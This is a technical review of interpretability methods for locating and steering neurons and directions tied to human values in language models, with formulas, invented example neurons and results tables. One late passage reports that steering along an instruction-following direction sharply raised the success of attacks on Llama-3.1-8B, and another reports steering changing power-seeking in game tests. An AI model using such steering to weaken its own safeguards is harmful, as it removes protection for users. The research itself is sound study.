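If the rationales in C-Voice name the value, the Integrity list could contain neurons that respond to the word "integrity". A high activity floor would exclude a neuron that fires only on that word, but not one that keeps firing from the word to the end of a long rationale. Removing each value's name and close synonyms from the rationales and running VAPE again would show how much of each list depends on those words.

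### The entropy score may miss the neurons that judge

The moral study compares a good and a bad version of the same phrase, while VAPE compares stories about one value with stories about another. These comparisons tend to select different neurons.

Every C-Voice story has both a good and a bad option, so a neuron that responds to acceptability would do so in the stories for all twelve values. Its firing rates would be nearly equal across the values, and VAPE would not select it. The stories for different values differ largely in subject matter. If the moral study's results apply here, VAPE probably finds neurons for subject matter and leaves out many of the neurons that the model uses to judge acceptability.

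That could still produce the drops in support that Hu and colleagues measured, because a model that no longer identifies what a dilemma is about may also rate its options differently. But this is an inference from a different kind of text. Liga and colleagues compared moral judgments with other judgments and did not compare values such as Justice and Patriotism, so neurons that distinguish one moral value from another could exist without appearing in their results.

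### Putting every value in the same settings

To prevent topic from passing for value, researchers could write dilemmas for all twelve values in each of 24 settings. In a bakery, for instance, an Integrity story could be about hiding a mistake with the change, an Equality story about making a foreign customer wait, and a Dedication story about leaving before the ovens are clean. If a neuron responds only to the setting and fires at rate $r_s$ in setting $s$, its rate for every value is

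$$p_v = \frac{1}{24}\sum_{s=1}^{24} r_s$$

A neuron that fires at the same rate for all twelve values has the maximum entropy, ln 12, so the score rejects it. C-Voice's 72,000 stories would allow 250 for each of the 288 combinations of value and setting. Some combinations, such as Patriotism in a bakery, would be awkward, and the strained stories could introduce unusual vocabulary.

Shared settings do not remove words that belong to the value, such as "cheat" and "fair". For these, researchers need matched versions of each story that differ in a few words, one in which the narrator upholds the value and one in which the narrator violates it. They could then apply the entropy formula to the change in firing between the versions:

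$$d_v = \left|\,p_v^{+} - p_v^{-}\,\right|$$

Here $p_v^{+}$ is the firing rate when the narrator upholds value $v$, and $p_v^{-}$ is the rate when the narrator violates it. It makes sense to count only the tokens from the edit onwards, because the two versions of the text are the same before it.

Suppose a neuron fires on 46% of these tokens when the narrator acts justly and on 40% in every other case. Its average rate is 43% for Justice and 40% for the other values. Its VAPE is 2.4847, only 0.0002 below the maximum. The differences $d_v$ are six percentage points for Justice and zero for the rest, so their entropy is zero. A neuron that responds to acceptability in general would have similar differences for all twelve values, and therefore a high entropy.

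This score would be sensitive to noise. If chance added half a point to each of the other eleven differences, the entropy would rise from zero to 1.839, the same as for neuron A in the earlier examples. Researchers would need to use enough text to keep chance differences small, and to exclude neurons whose largest difference falls below a set minimum.

### Controls of the same form, and new topics for the test

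Even then, a neuron that changes only for Justice among the twelve values might also change for things not on the list. The data should therefore include matched pairs about something other than a value, such as checking an oven's temperature with a thermometer versus guessing it.

These controls need the same form as the value stories. In an early test on Llama-3.2-1B, Liga and colleagues found that the average attention head had 2.25 times as much effect on moral pairs as on descriptive controls with different endings and answer words. The ratio was only 1.03 when the controls were pairs about other norms, with the same ending and answer words as the moral pairs. A poorly matched control can therefore make almost any component seem specific to morality, although the test does not show which of the differences between the controls mattered.

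Human readers should also check the labels. Liga and colleagues wrote 89 pairs to be moral, and nine still failed the raters' test. GPT-4o-mini's stories could easily fail more often. Instead of confirming a single label, raters could score each story on all twelve values, as the five raters did for the five standards. Researchers would then know which Justice stories are equally about Equality.

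Finally, researchers should not test neurons on the texts they used to select them. Liga and colleagues removed features from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that separated moral pairs from other norms. The moral preference score fell by 0.10 when they selected and tested the features on the same pairs, but by 0.054 when they used one half of the pairs for selection and the other for testing.

Hu and colleagues tested on different stories from those used to select the neurons, but both sets covered the same two topics per value. With their existing data, they could run a stricter test by selecting each value's neurons using stories on only one topic, deactivating them, and measuring support for the value on the other topic. For Dedication, they could select neurons using stories about conflicts between personal interests and social responsibilities, then test on the second topic. If support fell only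 on the topic used for selection, the neurons would be specific to that topic rather than to Dedication.

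## How do other ways of finding value neurons compare?

VAPE compares each value with the eleven others, using only how often neurons fire. Other methods compare a value with its opposite, or select neurons by what they add to the hidden state.

### Comparing a value with its opposite

Su and colleagues based their method, ValueLocate, on the idea that a person can hold a value or reject it. For each of Schwartz's four higher-order groups, GPT-4o wrote 80 short portraits of someone who holds the group's values and 80 of someone who holds the opposite values. It was told not to use the values' names or keywords, so a neuron that only detects the word "tradition" should be less likely to be selected as a value neuron. GPT-4o also wrote 15,000 questions about everyday dilemmas. The model under study reads a portrait, takes on that person's outlook and answers a question.

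For each prompt, Su and colleagues add up a neuron's activations over all tokens and count the neuron as active if the total is above zero. They then compute

$$\delta = p^{+} - p^{-}$$

where $p^{+}$ is the share of prompts on which the neuron is active when the portrait fits the value, and $p^{-}$ is the share when it fits the reverse. A neuron supports the value if $\delta$ is above 3 percentage points and opposes it if $\delta$ is below −3.

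Counting prompts instead of tokens changes which neurons can be selected. A neuron with an activation of 2 on one token of a prompt and −0.1 on the ten others has a total of 1, so it counts as active, although it fires on only 9% of the tokens. An activity floor near one half would exclude it from VAPE. ValueLocate also uses a fixed difference as its threshold instead of a percentile, so it may select no neurons if none in the model reach that threshold.

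Su and colleagues chose the 3-point threshold because the edited model's text quality levelled off there while its value scores were still high. They did not base it on the amount of noise. Their dataset averages 3,750 items per group. With that many independent prompts for each side, a neuron that has no preference and is active on half of all prompts would pass by chance 0.9% of the time. This rate would be lower if both sides used the same questions, or if the neuron were active on nearly all or very few prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 0.4% of each layer's neurons passed, or at most 57 per layer, so the chance rate isn't negligible. For all four groups, most of the selected neurons are around layer 15 of 32.

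To push the model towards a value, Su and colleagues set the positive activations of the opposing neurons to zero and multiply those of the supporting neurons by $1 + \gamma\delta$, usually with $\gamma = 2$. At that setting, the factor is only 1.06 for a neuron at the threshold and 1.4 for one with a $\delta$ of 20 points. Setting activations to zero is a much larger change, so it may account for much of the effect. Amplification also contributes something, since scores rose with $\gamma$.

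Su and colleagues compared ValueLocate with three methods developed for other purposes. LPIP scores neurons by how much they raise the log probability of a predicted fact. QRNCA uses gradients to find neurons that matter for a particular query, and discounts those that matter for many queries. CGVST uses gradients at a few special tokens to find neurons for a task. A judge model rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each answer expressed the value. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the four groups.

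| Method | Pushed towards the value | Pushed away from it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueLocate | 4.38 | 1.89 | 2.49 |
| CGVST | 4.10 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| LPIP | 3.99 | 2.09 | 1.90 |
| QRNCA | 3.99 | 2.16 | 1.83 |

ValueLocate did best, but CGVST, which wasn't designed for values, achieved a difference more than four fifths as large. Several different sets of neurons can apparently shift the values a model expresses, so a successful shift doesn't show that a method has found the neurons the model normally relies on. The comparison may also be uneven, because the amplification rule needs a $\delta$ for each neuron and the other methods don't produce one. The comparison didn't include entropy.

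CGVST did better in a few cases, such as Self-enhancement in Gemma-2-9B (4.32 against 4.28). Su and colleagues attribute this to "enjoying life", which belongs to both Self-enhancement and Openness to change. This overlap doesn't explain why CGVST also lowered Self-transcendence further in Qwen2-0.5B.

The best evidence for ValueLocate comes from an experiment in which Su and colleagues edited only 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 of the selected neurons for each group. Scores rose steadily with the number edited, while editing equally many random neurons made no substantial difference. These results support a causal effect on the value, but Su and colleagues did not test whether the effect is specific, for example by measuring whether editing the Conservation neurons also changed Self-transcendence.

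### Selecting neurons by what they write

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) focus on the side effects that changing one value has on others in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*. Their method, NeVA, starts with 100 pairs of matched examples for each of Schwartz's ten values. In every layer, they train a linear probe on 70% of the pairs to tell the two examples in a pair apart, and they keep the layer only if the probe is more than 95% accurate on the rest. The probe's weights give a direction in the hidden state for that value.

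Yang and colleagues then compute the cosine $s$ between the direction and each neuron's row in $W_2$, which is what the neuron adds to the hidden state. Neurons with a large positive $s$ support the value, and those with a large negative $s$ oppose it. The selection doesn't use firing rates. They usually keep 3% of the neurons in each layer. In LLaMA-3-8B they edit layers 11 to 26. If all sixteen layers pass the accuracy test, this gives about 6,900 neurons per value, roughly twelve times as many as the average English list in the value study by Hu and colleagues.

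While the model runs, NeVA changes each selected neuron's activation $m$ to

$$m' = m\,\big(1 + \mathrm{sign}(m)\,\mathrm{sign}(s)\,\beta\big)$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, NeVA multiplies a supporting neuron's activation by 1.9 if it is positive and by 0.1 if it is negative, and swaps these factors for opposing neurons. In the plain feed-forward block, the one the paper writes out, each of these changes moves the hidden state further along the probe's direction. NeVA is therefore closer to steering with a direction than its description as neuron editing suggests, although the size of its push depends on how active the selected neurons already are.

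To test the method, Yang and colleagues asked the model 100 questions per value, such as whether David should help a friend move if it means missing a weekend away with his partner. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each answer favoured the value, and the control success rate is the share that did. For Achievement, the unedited LLaMA-3-8B scored 6% and NeVA raised this to 52%. Editing the same number of random neurons left the scores close to those of the unedited model. NeVA's edits lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only slightly, from 65.7% to 64.1% on average.

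### Measuring value leakage

Yang and colleagues call it value leakage when steering towards one value also strengthens another. Let $C_i(j)$ be the control success rate for value $j$ while the model is steered towards value $i$, and $C_0(j)$ the rate without steering. The leakage ratio is

$$R_{j,i} = \frac{\max\big(C_i(j) - C_0(j),\,0\big)}{C_j(j) - C_0(j)}$$

The measure divides the unintended rise in value $j$ by the rise achieved when steering towards $j$ on purpose. Suppose that steering towards Power raises Achievement from 6% to 20%, a rise of 14 points. NeVA can raise Achievement by 46 points when Achievement is the target, so the ratio is 14/46, or 0.30. The measure ignores any decrease in a value.

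The ratio, averaged over the 90 pairs of different values in LLaMA-3-8B, was 0.402 for NeVA and 0.673 for ConVA, a 2025 method by Jin and colleagues that steers with whole directions. Yang and colleagues describe the difference as a 40% reduction in unintended activation.

NeVA's lower ratio could come partly from its larger gain in the targeted value, which is the ratio's denominator. ConVA raised Achievement only from 6% to 28%, a gain of 22 points, so an unintended rise of 14 points would give a ratio of 0.64 for ConVA and 0.30 for NeVA. At these gains, ConVA's average ratio would correspond to an unintended rise of about 15 points and NeVA's to about 18. The ratio alone therefore can't show that NeVA causes smaller unintended rises, though this calculation doesn't show that it causes larger ones, because the gains may differ for other values.

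Dividing by the gain is still reasonable for someone who wants to know the side effects of a given amount of control. Researchers could settle the matter by comparing the methods at equal strength. With 1% of neurons instead of 3%, NeVA scored 33% on Achievement, close to ConVA's 28%, so they could measure the leakage at that setting.

The wording of the questions is another problem. In all four examples the paper prints, a "yes" favours the value: David should help, Hannah should aim for partner, Alex should go on the company retreat, and Ava should take the celebrity chef's class. The judge's instructions also count an answer that weighs pros and cons as not favouring the value. An edit that only made the model more decisive and agreeable could therefore raise the scores for both the target value and the nine others. Rewording half of the questions so that "no" favours the value would expose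 this.

General agreeableness can't fully explain NeVA's leakage, because most of it stayed within the same higher-order group, as Schwartz's theory predicts for related values, while ConVA's leakage spread widely across groups.

Researchers could compute the same ratio for VAPE from the 12-by-12 heat maps that Hu and colleagues already have. The signs would have to change, because Hu and colleagues lower support instead of raising it.

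### Neurons for intrinsic and prompted values

A model can express a value because training inclined it to or because it was prompted to. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* finds neurons for each case. Like NeVA, it works back from directions to neurons, but it derives the directions from the model's own answers.

The researchers took 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots and had the model answer them with and without an instruction to prioritise a value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The researchers averaged the hidden states over each answer. Within each condition, they then subtracted the mean for answers that did not express the value from the mean for those that did. This gives each value an intrinsic direction, from the answers without the instruction, and a prompted direction, from the answers with it. The two directions span a plane.

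The researchers then projected each neuron's row in $W_2$ onto this plane and normally kept the 15% of neurons with the longest projections. They classified a neuron as common to both kinds of expression if its projection lay within 30 degrees of the axis that the two directions share, and as unique to one kind if it lay within 30 degrees of that kind's own axis. They call the common neurons "shared", meaning that they are involved in both kinds of expression of a single value, though the term usually refers to neurons that respond to several values.

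In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the number of common neurons ranged from 5,663 when the researchers kept the top 1% to 36,929 when they kept the top 30%. At every setting, common neurons outnumbered the neurons unique to either kind. If the projections pointed in random directions, each of the three groups would contain a sixth of the neurons, so the classification rule doesn't favour the common group. But the number of common neurons varies more than sixfold with the threshold, so it is weak evidence of how many value neurons the model has.

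The researchers tested the neurons by multiplying the neurons' activations by 7 in Qwen2.5-7B and by 2 in Llama-3.1-8B. The models then filled in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, rating how similar various people were to themselves on a six-point scale. The table shows the average rise in score across the ten values.

| Neurons amplified | Qwen2.5-7B, English | Qwen2.5-7B, five languages | Llama-3.1-8B, English | Llama-3.1-8B, five languages |
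|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to both | +1.28 | +1.44 | +1.07 | +0.72 |
| Intrinsic only | +0.03 | +0.39 | +0.43 | +0.47 |
| Prompted only | +0.66 | +0.86 | +0.59 | +0.64 |

The common neurons had the largest effect, but there were also more of them. The researchers selected all the neurons using English answers, so the effects in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean are evidence that the neurons do more than detect English words. But in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, amplifying any of the three groups raised scores in English and lowered the average score across the five languages.

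The paper also uses a language model to describe individual neurons based on the texts that activate them most. Some common neurons for Security respond to institutional risk and safety, and some for Universalism respond to social ideals and collective welfare. Some intrinsic neurons for Achievement respond to personal projects, effort and setbacks. Prompted neurons for Security are more likely to respond to words such as "warning" and "threat".

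Only 8.7% of the neurons had a description with a recognisable connection to a value when the researchers kept the top 1%, and 5.0% when they kept the top 30%. Some of the other descriptions name common function words. The researchers selected neurons by what they write to the hidden state, while the descriptions concern what makes them fire, so an unrelated description doesn't necessarily mean the method failed. A neuron that fires on "I" could push the hidden state towards Achievement every time. It would fire about equally often in first-person stories about all twelve Chinese values, so VAPE would miss it.

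### Entropy against three other scores

None of the studies so far compares its method with the entropy score. The only direct comparison using a fixed number of neurons is in the culture study by Zhao and colleagues, who asked three models about pictures from 25 cultures, such as one of an Indian sesame sweet. All the questions were in English, so the language could not reveal the culture. They recorded firing rates on half of the questions, using only those the model answered correctly, and tested on the other half.

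They selected 1% of the neurons for each culture in four ways. The simplest was to take the neurons with the highest firing rate for the culture. Another was LAPE, with an extra step to give every culture the same number of neurons. They also ranked neurons by how far the firing rate for a culture lies from the neuron's average over all cultures:

$$\left|\,p_c - \bar p\,\right|$$

The last method was their own, Contrastive Activation Margin, or ConAct. It assigns each neuron only to the culture with the highest firing rate and scores it by the lead over the runner-up:

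$$p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

Zhao and colleagues then deactivated each culture's neurons and measured the change in accuracy on that culture and on the others. The table shows the change on that culture minus the change on the others, in percentage points. A more negative number means the damage was more specific to that culture.

| Model | Firing rate | Entropy | Deviation from the mean | ConAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
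| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.08 | −0.05 | −3.33 | −4.88 |
| Pangea-7B | +0.11 | −0.38 | −2.86 | −3.61 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | +0.24 | +0.01 | −0.93 | −0.76 |

ConAct was clearly the best method in two models, and the entropy method, LAPE, had almost no culture-specific effect in any model. In Qwen2.5-VL, deactivating a culture's ConAct neurons lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on that culture and 0.6 on others, while deactivating its LAPE neurons slightly raised accuracy on both. In LLaVA, deviation from the mean was ahead of ConAct by 0.17 points, a difference that sampling error alone could produce with about 5,200 test questions. ConAct was ahead in LLaVA too when measured by the share of answers that changed.

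The LLaVA results also show that a deactivation test can easily mislead if it measures only the target culture. Deactivating LAPE neurons lowered performance on that culture by 4.43 points, the largest drop of any method, but it lowered performance on other cultures by 4.44 points, so the effect was not specific to the target culture.

This counts against VAPE, because value stories in one language are more like culture questions in English than like texts in seven languages, where entropy did better than the other scores that take little compute. But the comparison was not quite fair to entropy, because its lists for different cultures could overlap, while ConAct's could not. Entropy was used only to choose a pool of neurons, and each culture's list consisted of the neurons in that pool that were most active for it, so the same neuron could be on many lists. If two cultures' lists are nearly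 the same, deactivating the neurons on either list must have nearly the same effect, however well entropy ranked them. Assigning each low-entropy neuron only to its top culture would show how much of the gap comes from the score and how much from the assignment rule.

Still, there are reasons to expect ConAct to do better at finding neurons for a single value. Here are the scores for four invented neurons from earlier examples, with differences in percentage points.

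| Firing rates | Entropy | Deviation from the mean, for Justice | ConAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice 60%, others 5% | 1.839 | 50.4 | 55 |
| Justice and Equality 60%, others 5% | 1.772 | 45.8 | 0 |
| Justice 60%, others 50% | 2.4835 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Justice 0.6%, others 0.05% | 1.839 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Unlike entropy, ConAct ranks the Justice-only neuron first. It gives the two-value neuron a score of zero and ranks the nearly silent neuron far down, even without an activity floor. Deviation from the mean can also find a neuron that goes quiet for one value. If a neuron's rate is 0% for Justice and 100% for every other value, its rate for Justice is 91.7 points below the mean.

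Because ConAct is strict, it can discard neurons that similar values share. If Justice and Rule of Law activate the same neurons, as their overlapping definitions suggest, those neurons score near zero for both. Merging the two labels would recover them. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they pooled the questions from six Indian languages into one culture. ConAct's score also depends on only two of the twelve rates, so an error in the second-highest rate changes it directly. Because ConAct selects the top 1% of neurons, it always returns some, as a percentile cutoff on entropy does.

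### Steering with whole directions

If a value is spread over thousands of neurons, researchers might do better to work with a direction in the hidden state than with individual neurons. ConVA trains a probe in each layer and adds the resulting direction to the hidden state, scaled for each prompt. This changes nearly every entry of the hidden state a little.

The evidence on whether directions or neurons steer better is mixed. NeVA scored far higher than ConVA on Achievement, but in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, directions had the stronger effect. Averaged over five languages, the prompted direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's questionnaire scores by 2.21 points and the intrinsic direction by 1.74, compared with 1.44 for the common neurons. Neither study matched the interventions for strength or damage to other abilities, so these results do not conflict.

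The method for finding a direction also matters. At a fixed strength, the intrinsic directions that *Dual Mechanisms* computed from differences in means raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores by 2.41 points. Directions from probes on the same hidden states raised them by 1.72 points, although the probes separated the answers almost perfectly. Since ConVA uses probes, they may account for some of its weakness.

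Some evidence exists for directions but not for neuron lists. The same study steered Qwen2.5-7B as it played the text-based games of MACHIAVELLI, a test that records power-seeking and ethical violations. Steering along the prompted direction for Power raised the power-seeking score by 11.3%, and steering along the one for Benevolence lowered it by 3.1%. The score is based on choices in a game, which are closer to behaviour than a stated percentage of support. The axes common to both kinds of expression also lay roughly in the order of Schwartz's circle, with a fit of about 0.6 to 0.7 (where 1 is perfect) at the level of the four groups.

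But a direction can pick up unwanted influences as easily as a list of neurons can. Yang and colleagues examined the tokens most strongly associated with each probe direction. For Conformity, these reasonably include "compliance" and "adherence". For Universalism, which concerns the welfare of all people and nature, nearly all of the top ten are spellings of "universal", so that direction seems to reflect the value's name at least as much as the value itself.

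Prompted directions also contain a component that promotes instruction-following and has little to do with values. *Dual Mechanisms* subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each of ten values, and the differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476. Steering along their average made models follow instructions more readily, including harmful ones. Combining this steering with prompts that encouraged compliance raised the success rate of one set of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 13.3% to 97.2%. ValueLocate also relies on prompts, but it gives the model a portrait to imitate on both sides of the comparison, so neurons for following instructions should be about equally active on both sides and mostly drop out of $\delta$.

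Directions for different values can overlap, which is a likely source of leakage. Reblitz-Richardson's directions for different moral foundations had an average cosine of about 0.25. At that average, adding one unit of the care direction also moves the hidden state about a quarter of a unit along the fairness direction. Researchers could remove the part of each value's direction that lies along the others before steering, but it is hard to predict how much this would weaken the steering. When *Dual Mechanisms* removed the overlap between the two directions for the same value, the prompted direction's effect fell from 2.21 points to 1.62, and the intrinsic direction's fell from 1.74 to 0.47.

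### One value against its opposite, or against the others

The methods need different texts, and the texts largely determine what a researcher can conclude.

| Method | Texts needed | What the selection compares | What it selects by |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAPE | Texts labelled with one of several values | One value with the others | Spread of firing rates |
| ConAct | The same | One value with its closest rival | Lead in firing rate |
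| ValueLocate | Portraits of a value and its reverse, with questions | A value with its opposite | Share of prompts on which a neuron is active |
| NeVA | Matched pairs of examples for each value | The two sides of each pair | What a neuron adds to the hidden state |
| *Dual Mechanisms* | Thousands of answers, sorted by whether they express the value | Expressing a value with not expressing it | What a neuron adds to the hidden state |
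| ConVA | Matched pairs of examples for each value | The two sides of each pair | No neurons, only a direction |

VAPE and ConAct can identify neurons that distinguish Justice from Patriotism, but not neurons that distinguish justice from injustice. ValueLocate, NeVA and *Dual Mechanisms* are suited to the second task, but they have no step to exclude neurons that also distinguish other values from their opposites. Three more invented neurons illustrate the difference. Their firing rates are for stories in which the narrator upholds or violates a value, with equal numbers of each.

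| Neuron | Justice upheld | Justice violated | Each other value upheld | Each other value violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 60% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| E | 55% | 45% | 55% | 45% |
| F | 55% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Neuron D responds to the subject of justice, whether or not anyone acts justly. VAPE ranks it highly, but a comparison of opposites rejects it. Neuron E responds to good conduct of any kind, and neuron F only to just conduct. VAPE misses both because pooling the two kinds of story gives each neuron a firing rate of 50% for all twelve values. A comparison of opposites finds both but lists them under Justice without distinguishing between them.

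Applying the entropy formula to the differences between the two sides, as in the previous section, would separate F from both D and E, but researchers would need texts for both sides of every value on the list. For Schwartz's groups, they would also have to choose the opposites carefully, because someone who rejects Conservation may sound much like someone who embraces Openness to change, the opposite group on the circle. The same neuron could therefore fire for both.
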